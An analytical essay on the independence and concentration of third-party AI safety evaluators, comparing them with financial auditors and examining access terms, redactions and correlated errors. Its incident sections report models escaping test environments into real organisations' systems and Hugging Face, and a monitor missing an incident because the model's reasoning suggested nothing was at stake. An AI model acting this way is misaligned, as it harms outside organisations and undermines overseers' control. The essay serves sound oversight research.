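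Accenture's figures could mislead in the same way. Receiving $200 million a year from Anthropic would provide more than 15 per cent of revenue for any business with less than about $1.3 billion, and Faculty is almost certainly smaller than that. For staff who work full-time inside Anthropic, the share is 100 per cent. Their promotion might depend on a manager whose targets depend on renewing the contract. It would make more sense to apply the threshold to the business unit that writes the report, and to forbid Accenture's sales staff from influencing evaluators' pay.

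Evidence from ordinary audits is more reassuring than the Enron case. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined 6,747 American companies and the 499 local offices that audited them. The largest client of each big audit firm accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the sales that the firm audited nationally, but the average client accounted for about 8 per cent of the sales that its local office audited. If dependence made auditors lenient, we would expect an office to be easier on its larger clients.

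The researchers looked at 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, 224 of which had received a warning from their auditor that they might not survive another year. Companies often change auditors after such a warning, so it is a fair test of whether an auditor will risk losing a client. Auditors seem to have been stricter with their most important clients. Companies that mattered more to the auditor's local office were more likely to receive a warning, and in the wider sample their managers also seemed to have less room to adjust profits.

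Francis sent the paper to the American securities regulator in September 2000, when the regulator was considering banning auditors from consulting for their audit clients. He told the regulator he had found no evidence that dependence on large clients made auditors less objective. He held a KPMG-named professorship, which shows that the big audit firms' money reached academics who studied auditors, though it doesn't invalidate his result.

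The study's measure of client importance is poorly suited to cases like Enron. It is based on the logarithm of each client's sales because this tracks audit fees well, but logarithms shrink the differences between very large and small companies. If an office has two clients, one with sales of $10 billion and one with $100 million, the larger client's importance comes out at 56 to 67 per cent, depending on the unit used for sales, though it has 99 per cent of the sales. The measure also leaves out consulting fees, which made up over half of what Enron paid Andersen.

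Later work answers part of this objection. *Client Importance and Audit Quality* used actual fees, including fees for other services, and examined individual partners as well as offices and whole firms. It too found that auditors were stricter with clients that paid a larger share of their fees. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite another study whose results are consistent with those of Reynolds and Francis. So large clients appear to usually make auditors more cautious, even if they occasionally make one more lenient, with disastrous results.

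Reynolds and Francis attribute auditors' caution with large clients to lawsuits and damage to reputation, both of which are worse when a large client fails. They calculate that a claim for a 10 per cent fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual global revenue of any of the big audit firms. Investors can see such a fall and sue the auditor. AI evaluators have no comparable history of lawsuits, and a flaw they miss may never be discovered. They might therefore be as exposed to their largest clients' influence as auditors are, without the risk that makes auditors careful.

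### Evaluators that charge and evaluators that don't

METR refuses payment, so it has no fee to lose by publishing a harsh report. In the formula above, R is therefore zero, and honesty is the better choice even if the chance of discovery is tiny. METR still depends on others for access and donations, and it must raise more donations whenever it takes on more work, while a company that charges can hire more people as demand grows. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now", and METR's small staff is part of the reason.

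Investors can make a for-profit evaluator temporarily independent of client fees. Vals AI, for example, has about 30 employees and raised $40 million in a funding round. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, which is a guess, that money would pay for them for over three years without any clients. But investors expect a return, so the company eventually has to replace their money with revenue. If most of that revenue came from a few developers, Vals AI would be as dependent on them as an evaluator that had relied on fees from the start.

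A for-profit evaluator could avoid depending on a few developers by also selling to businesses that buy AI, which mostly want accurate results because choosing a bad product would harm them. If it earned half its income from many such businesses and the rest equally from four developers, each developer would supply 12.5 per cent, which is below the auditing threshold. The businesses would also have a reason to leave if they learned that the evaluator flattered developers. Vals AI's tests of models on industry-specific tasks seem well suited to this market. Few businesses would pay to know whether an unreleased model could help to build a biological weapon, so the market is less promising for an evaluator that studies that question.

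Nobody appears to have compared the findings of paid and unpaid evaluators of frontier AI. Anthropic may soon make a comparison possible, since it pays Faculty while METR uses its own funds. But METR has Anthropic's highest level of access, while Faculty's partnership is at an early stage and its access is more limited. If METR reported more problems, its greater access might be the reason. A fair test would give both teams the same questions, time and documents.

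Mixed funding also lets a developer influence which evaluators grow. Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators until a common system exists, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. A developer in that position can fund fifty new hires at an evaluator it likes and leave a stricter one to raise its own money. The stricter evaluator would then have fewer people to work on its next report, even if the developer never interfered with any report.

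## Dependence for access, donations, ownership and jobs

An unpaid evaluator can still lose access by publishing a harsh report, because the developer may not invite it back. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, they acknowledged that they worried about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they stood by their findings.

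This is the best evidence available that access can influence a report when no fee is involved. The two groups were worried about their own next invitation, and also that a developer that regretted admitting METR might refuse everyone else. In the honesty condition based on DeAngelo's argument, R stood for the future profit from a client, which is zero for METR. If R also includes what METR could learn inside OpenAI next year, it may be large, and probably largest for the evaluators who care most about preventing a disaster.

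### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. Those in the third have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee. METR is so far the only evaluator in this tier. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's six-person team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

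SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps approval rights over new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. That is a sensible reason to begin with restrictions, but SecureBio's promotion then depends on the company it is reviewing. If SecureBio wrote a harsh review and Anthropic withheld approval, outsiders might never learn of it.

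OpenAI agreed on separate terms with each of its four embedded evaluators. The table compares these terms with METR's terms at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November announcements at length.

| Arrangement | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
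| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developer, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, except those about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
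| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public as the work progresses |

METR has a much wider remit at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assignment there was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities, designs its own experiments and can sample saved versions of the model and records from the monitoring system. But if the worst failure happened in a different run, METR could miss it even if its work were excellent. METR and OpenAI had also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but hadn't settled what it would cover.

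Even so, the November terms improve on OpenAI's summer pilot. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo, by contrast, can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

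### Talking to employees

OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

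Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a safety monitor for a weekend. If the logs show it, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If no logs exist, OpenAI decides whether to confirm the story, and without confirmation readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule is reasonable in that an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, but it makes problems that left no records the hardest to publish, and those are the problems on which employees are most useful. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said of such interviews that employees "help you find your blind spots". An engineer who isn't on the approved list could also raise the problem only with the employer's knowledge.

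OpenAI's staff had another reason to be careful, because the company had dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and that its security officers examined their personal phones. Korbak and Balesni attribute their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. OpenAI says it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns.

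Outsiders can't tell who is right in that dispute, but the dismissals could discourage other employees either way, because someone who isn't sure which conversations are allowed will probably say less to an evaluator. CNBC reports that Balesni, who is a party to the dispute, wrote on X that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to third parties.

All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get such access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Balesni said that in the week he left, even after Altman's promise, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what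 the evaluators would investigate.

OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those most important for the safety claims under assessment. OpenAI also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. The critics' main complaint, however, is that the access is narrow, which it can be even when it is deep. The published terms support them on this point, because an employee doesn't usually need permission to talk to a colleague.

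### What METR could say in November

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It is the fullest test so far of what an outsider can publish after seeing a developer's confidential information. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR reviewed scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal analyses, and interviewed about 15 key employees. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

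METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. With similarly high uncertainty, METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

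METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, describe its access in general terms and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It could also say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and they did. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

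Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow AI progress, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers could still see that Anthropic's combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They could also see informal polls in which staff using the newest internal model claimed to work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. METR reported that it had seen no evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months, but said that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times and that it wasn't confident in its assessment. Readers would need the redacted analysis to judge how far to trust that conclusion.

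Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business.

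Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers knew that the public evidence was incomplete, but this couldn't help them find a mistake in METR's analysis. A second evaluator with the same access could have looked for one. According to McCandlish, the assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so Anthropic's broad right to redact came from different terms. METR's third-tier terms allow only narrowly defined redactions, so future reports might contain more evidence.

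It is also unclear whether Anthropic disliked the result. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Dario Amodei had been calling for slower development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Some investors might welcome faster progress even if it worried regulators.

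An earlier case is a better test of whether METR would publish criticism. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR published the review in May, and Anthropic gave METR the highest level of access in October.

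### One evaluator, one developer

Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted more control in the autumn than they eventually announced. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and a week later it announced that it had no veto over METR. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions, and said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

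The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have a developer's employees watch the embedded team work. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Exclusivity would reduce the number of available evaluators even if none of them closed. Suppose four evaluators can do a certain kind of assessment, six developers want it, and each evaluator can staff three assignments at once. Together the evaluators can take on twelve assignments, enough for each developer to have two evaluators. If each evaluator can work for only one developer, four developers get one evaluator each and two get none. Giving all six developers two each would then require twelve evaluators.

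The effect is much milder if the rule applies only to individuals. METR could then keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, as long as the teams didn't share secrets. A waiting period between assignments would make the rule more restrictive. Someone doing back-to-back four-month assignments could work at four developers in sixteen months, but at only one with a year's wait after each assignment.

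An organisation-wide ban would also make every evaluator depend on one developer for all its embedded work. Evaluators would lose the chance to compare developers, and one that fell out with its client would have no other embedded work. In return, developers might show evaluators more. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may work for competitors, so it could presumably be more open with an exclusive evaluator. That could justify exclusivity for a few people examining the most sensitive material, but hardly for whole organisations when there are so few of them. METR had agreements with both companies by November, so neither seems to have insisted on an organisation-wide ban in its case.

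### Donors and future employers

The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, tried to define what independence requires in its September letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluators they embed, or pay them according to their findings. It recommends several evaluators at each developer and access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including one-on-one conversations with staff. It also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. Under its terms, developers could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process.

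The Forum had already published a more detailed standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. An evaluation meets it only if the developer exercised no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers, for instance, whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators must also disclose equity stakes that developers or their competitors hold in them.

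The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are too close to the industry for such rules to make them independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the connections between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators. Staff move between all three. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI has chosen both organisations as evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded those companies' inspectors.

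Bak-Coleman doesn't show that a donor changed a finding, and donors can have conflicting interests. Someone with shares in Anthropic might lose money if an evaluator found a serious danger, but might also have funded evaluators out of a sincere fear of AI. The second motive could make evaluators too alarmist instead of too lenient. Past employment doesn't reliably show which way someone is biased either, since some of OpenAI's fiercest critics used to work there. But Bak-Coleman's main concern is whether the public can trust the arrangement. He applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many people who knew those details would probably trust it materially less.

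After that post, people involved in the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. He responded with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that the standard has large gaps. Its question about simultaneous employment doesn't cover a job that ended last month, a past consulting contract or a pending offer. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. He adds that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and that it lets donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed.

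For example, one of the evaluators on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's disclosures, so METR was more open than the question required. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, and METR could have had the evaluator step aside from the assessment or postpone the talks.

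Job offers are especially a problem in a small field because developers and evaluators want the same people. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that assessors may later join companies they have evaluated. Those who come from developers may also hold shares that they can't sell for some time. A strict ban on either would remove some conflicts but also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. Requiring disclosure for several years and barring assessors from evaluating a recent or prospective employer would exclude far fewer of them.

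### When a developer buys in

An evaluator can lose its independence as soon as a developer buys a stake in it. In early 2025, Scale AI announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and presented itself as the institute's first independent model evaluator. The two would develop tests together, and developers of any size could have Scale run them and choose whether to share the results with governments. The arrangement was meant to spare the government from building its own testing facilities. In June, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

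Since Meta invested in Scale, a competitor would have to consider whether to let a company half-owned by Meta test its unreleased models. The public would also have reason to doubt any favourable result Scale reported for Meta's models, even though the investment didn't make Scale's researchers less skilled. The Forum's condition against ownership by developers would rule Scale out as an embedded evaluator. A developer that buys an evaluator therefore reduces the number of independent ones, and leaves none in an area where that evaluator was the only specialist.

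OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, and a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The proposed price was over four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in its February funding round. Goodfire was not sold, and its managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long term if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. In November it became one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators.

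The prospect of such a sale could matter more than any fee. A founder with a hypothetical 10 per cent stake in Goodfire would receive $500 million from a $5 billion sale. She might hesitate to publish a damaging report about a company that had recently made such an offer and might make another. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that its managers value independence, although they reportedly also had a commercial reason to refuse.

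Anthropic also took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, as Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports. The Information put its contribution at $1 million. If Anthropic still holds the shares, one of OpenAI's evaluators is partly owned by OpenAI's main competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this but wouldn't forbid it. A stake that small is unlikely to give Anthropic control. The gap in the rule is more dangerous, because a competitor could in principle buy control of an evaluator and still comply with AEF-1.

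### Does scarcity help an evaluator bargain?

Concentration among evaluators may partly protect them from this dependence. If METR is the only evaluator that governments and journalists trust on a certain question, a developer that drops it will have trouble finding a convincing replacement. METR can then insist on better terms than it could if five similar groups wanted the same work.

The conditions METR can obtain from a developer depend on the developer's alternatives. Suppose METR's presence is worth 10 to the developer in reputation and useful findings, and a rival that accepts weaker terms is worth 8. Having no embedded evaluator is worth 6 when few people care and 1 when refusing would cause a scandal. The developer will accept METR's conditions if their burden is no greater than the difference in value between METR and the developer's best alternative.

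| | Refusing evaluators is easy | Refusing evaluators causes a scandal |
|---|---|---|
| A more compliant rival is available | 2 | 2 |
| METR has no rival | 4 | 9 |

METR gains most when it has no rival and the developer can't comfortably refuse evaluation. In this example, public pressure alone doesn't help METR if the developer can satisfy the public by using the rival. The rival weakens METR only because it accepts less, so its presence needn't weaken METR if both insist on the same minimum terms.

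Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and still received the company's best terms in October, while SecureBio, which had less of a track record with Anthropic, started in the lowest tier. OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI would have been embarrassed if the investigators had left and said why.

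But METR had the same reputation when it negotiated with OpenAI and got a much narrower assignment than it had asked for, so its scarcity can't explain the whole difference between the two agreements. Anthropic may have been more willing to admit outsiders, or more concerned to keep its chief executive's public promise. Both companies were also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack, the White House accord and the Forum's letter, which more than 200 researchers had signed by October. Terms might have improved that autumn even if the companies had had twenty evaluators to choose from.

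Other evaluators had less success. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity in September. Two months later, Transluce accepted a six-week assignment at OpenAI in which it could speak only to approved researchers, well short of the access the letter called for. It may have reasonably judged that limited access was better than none. An evaluator's threat to walk away is weak when it wants access for the public's sake as well as its own. METR and Redwood's concern about discouraging developers suggests that even the most respected evaluators feel this constraint.

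The agreements of 2026 show that a few respected evaluators can win publication rights without charging fees or having legal backing. We can't tell how much their scarcity helped from two developers and a handful of deals made under the same public pressure. Outsiders also see mainly the deals that evaluators accepted. If an evaluator had rejected OpenAI's terms and kept the talks confidential, the public could not know what it had asked for or why OpenAI had refused.

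## What goes wrong when many developers rely on the same evaluator

An evaluator that every developer needs can insist on better terms, but every developer is exposed to its mistakes, its closure and its waiting list. These are separate dangers. A common failure is a single fault or blind spot that affects every developer served by the same evaluator or method. An evaluator is indispensable when nobody could replace it, so governments and developers hesitate to punish or drop it even when it deserves it. A bottleneck forms when demand for evaluators' work exceeds their capacity, so assessments are late, rushed or not done at all.

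A market can have one of these problems without the others. If ten evaluators all ran the same faulty test, the fault would affect every developer, though losing one evaluator would hardly matter. A single evaluator with plenty of staff would be indispensable but wouldn't have a queue.

### One fault, four developers

The clearest example in 2026 of one evaluator's failure affecting several developers involved Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking abilities. It ran exercises in which models attacked fictional companies. Some of its test environments were connected to the internet when they should have been sealed off, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the systems of real organisations.

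Anthropic found the fault only because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a different test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, all involving Irregular's environments. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular says it informed all the affected developers in late July, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*.

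| Developer | How it learned of the fault | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July, when Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August, when OpenAI announced it |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | First week of August, when Meta confirmed it |
| Google | From Irregular, end of July | 18 September, when Google confirmed a newspaper report |

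The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had told the three organisations its model reached, but didn't think it needed to tell the public because the model hadn't damaged them. Meta said little beyond confirming that its case resembled the others.

It therefore took seven weeks for the public to learn that one supplier's mistake had affected four developers. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that we should read the events as a problem of managing suppliers, because they came from one misconfigured environment. They would have been evidence of what models can do if four developers had separately lost control of four models. She is mostly right, although Anthropic later concluded that its models had also behaved recklessly.

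Irregular could have shown much earlier that the problem was shared. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company wouldn't say whether the fault had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. Outsiders could have guessed that Google was affected, since Irregular's website listed it as a customer, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that month.

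In mid-August, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It gave no total number of incidents, only phrases such as "a handful of cases". Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google didn't comment for another month.

Irregular may have had good reason to stay silent, since an evaluator that works for rivals has to keep each one's secrets, and each client would expect to announce its own incident. But when each client decides separately when to disclose, the public doesn't learn the full extent of a shared fault until the last one does so.

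### Where the accounts differ

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how much went wrong. Irregular wrote that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that the developers' disclosures didn't describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic reported three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario. In September, it added a fourth, from January, that its first review had missed. That incident happened in a test built by the same partner.

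Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents one incident. One mistake in how Irregular connected its environments could have affected several scenarios, which would explain most of the differences between the two accounts. It wouldn't support the claim about a single scenario, and Anthropic's account is more detailed.

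Constantin places the incidents in May, which fits Google's, but Anthropic's date from January and April. If the January incident had the same cause, the fault lasted about six months without any of the four clients noticing. The Irish Times also connected Irregular with the Hugging Face attack, apparently in error, because OpenAI says the attack was separate and Martin reports the same.

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that both companies could have checked the environments and read the logs more carefully. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the company fixed the problem on the day "everything happened", presumably meaning the day Irregular learned of it.

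Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish a job, which typically involves thousands of simulations on several models. When several developers want results that quickly from one small company, a bottleneck there can cause a failure that affects all of them.

### Would four evaluators have failed less often?

Suppose each evaluator has a 10 per cent chance each year of leaving its test environments open. If four developers share one evaluator, there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault affects all four. If each has its own and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected rises to 34 per cent, but the chance that all four are affected falls to 0.01 per cent. On average, 0.4 developers are affected per year in either case.

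Using more evaluators spreads failures out without making them rarer. That is an improvement only if simultaneous failures do more damage together than they would separately. They might, because testing can stop everywhere at once. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests in July and had resumed outside ones by 31 August. Irregular also paused the affected tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident, paused its riskiest cyber tests, and could resume most of its work only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For part of August, developers therefore had fewer places to test their models' hacking ability.

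A shared evaluator also gives more clients a chance to catch its mistakes. If each client has a 25 per cent chance of noticing a fault in a given month, the chance that at least one of four clients notices is 68 per cent. The evaluator can then correct the fault for everyone. With four separate evaluators, each developer would have only its own 25 per cent chance of noticing. Something like this happened in July, when Anthropic found the fault and Irregular warned OpenAI, Meta and Google within days.

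This works only if the clients look, and the affected runs were hard to find. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have at most about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an affected one, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had mostly run automated checks on samples of its test records after the fact. The SC Media column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that clients depend on infrastructure they often can't inspect, and suggests they ask whether an evaluator could tell them, months later, which of their tests had used a faulty configuration.

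Other testers weren't obviously more careful. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose but didn't tell them clearly what they could do with it, and some acted outside the exercise. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test OpenAI ran itself. Within a few months, three organisations failed to contain models, for three different reasons. This is weak evidence that several evaluators would have failed separately, because we know of these failures from organisations that looked for them, and we don't know how many other testers looked and found nothing.

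AISI noticed faster than Irregular, which didn't detect its fault for months. AISI's security staff identified the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour of the first alert. A developer that had used both evaluators might have learned something by comparing how they ran their tests, even though both made mistakes.

Anthropic has since asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the tests, check the isolation each time and monitor the model as it works. This should make failures rarer at all of them. But evaluators that all use the same methods can also all miss the same problem. When Anthropic tried a new kind of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, it found that the monitor would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that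 nothing real was at stake.

### What a second opinion is worth

A developer can use two evaluators so that one catches what the other misses. This helps less if both tend to miss the same things.

Suppose each misses 20 per cent of serious faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If they use the same method and always reach the same result, both miss 20 per cent and the second evaluator has added nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

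q² + ρq(1 − q)

where q is the share that each evaluator misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent. If the first evaluator has missed a fault, the second then has a 60 per cent chance of missing it too, compared with 20 per cent if their errors were independent.

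Adding more evaluators doesn't solve this. The middle column of the table assumes that evaluators judge half of all serious faults identically and the other half independently, so the judgments of any two evaluators have a correlation of 0.5.

| Evaluators | All miss, independent errors | All miss, correlation of 0.5 | All miss, one shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 20% |
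| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

If evaluators' misses have a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred evaluators would together miss 10 per cent of serious faults. Five such evaluators do about as well as 1.4 independent ones. If the five had equal market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 2,000, but an index based on 1.4 effective evaluators would be about 7,000. For catching faults, five firms that use exactly the same method are as concentrated as a monopoly, even though a developer could choose among them and easily replace any one.

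Evaluators may share errors because they use the same public test questions, hire people with the same training, or rely on the same information from the developer. For example, when OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it tried to estimate the worst that a criminal could do by retraining them. Repeating that work would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. A good reviewer can spot a badly designed experiment, but is much less likely to notice that the experiment produced the wrong data. A reviewer who works from OpenAI's results is therefore more likely to share OpenAI's errors than someone who repeats the experiment.

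Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI evaluators, but researchers could do so by planting 100 known faults in models and having two evaluators test the models separately. If each evaluator missed 20 faults and four of those were the same, their errors would look independent. If 12 were the same, the correlation would be 0.5.

Adding a second evaluator can also increase false alarms. If two evaluators each wrongly object to 10 per cent of sound models and either can stop a release, together they would stop 19 per cent of sound models when their errors are independent, but 14.5 per cent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. So a developer has a legitimate reason to prefer evaluators who think alike, besides wanting an easy pass.

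### Andersen and the auditors who remained

Arthur Andersen was one of five accounting firms that audited nearly all large American companies. In March 2002, prosecutors announced an indictment of the firm for obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron, a client whose fees had been very important to its Houston office. Many clients left before the trial ended. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

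The US Government Accountability Office traced 1,085 former Andersen clients in *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) and found that 87 per cent had switched to one of the four large audit firms that remained. With equal shares, going from five firms to four raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration from 2,000 to 2,500. The office found no evidence that competition had suffered so far, but nearly nine in ten large companies it surveyed said they wouldn't consider a smaller auditor. A company also can't use an audit firm that does certain consulting work for it, and it may not want one that audits its closest competitor, so having four firms in the market could leave it with only one or two choices.

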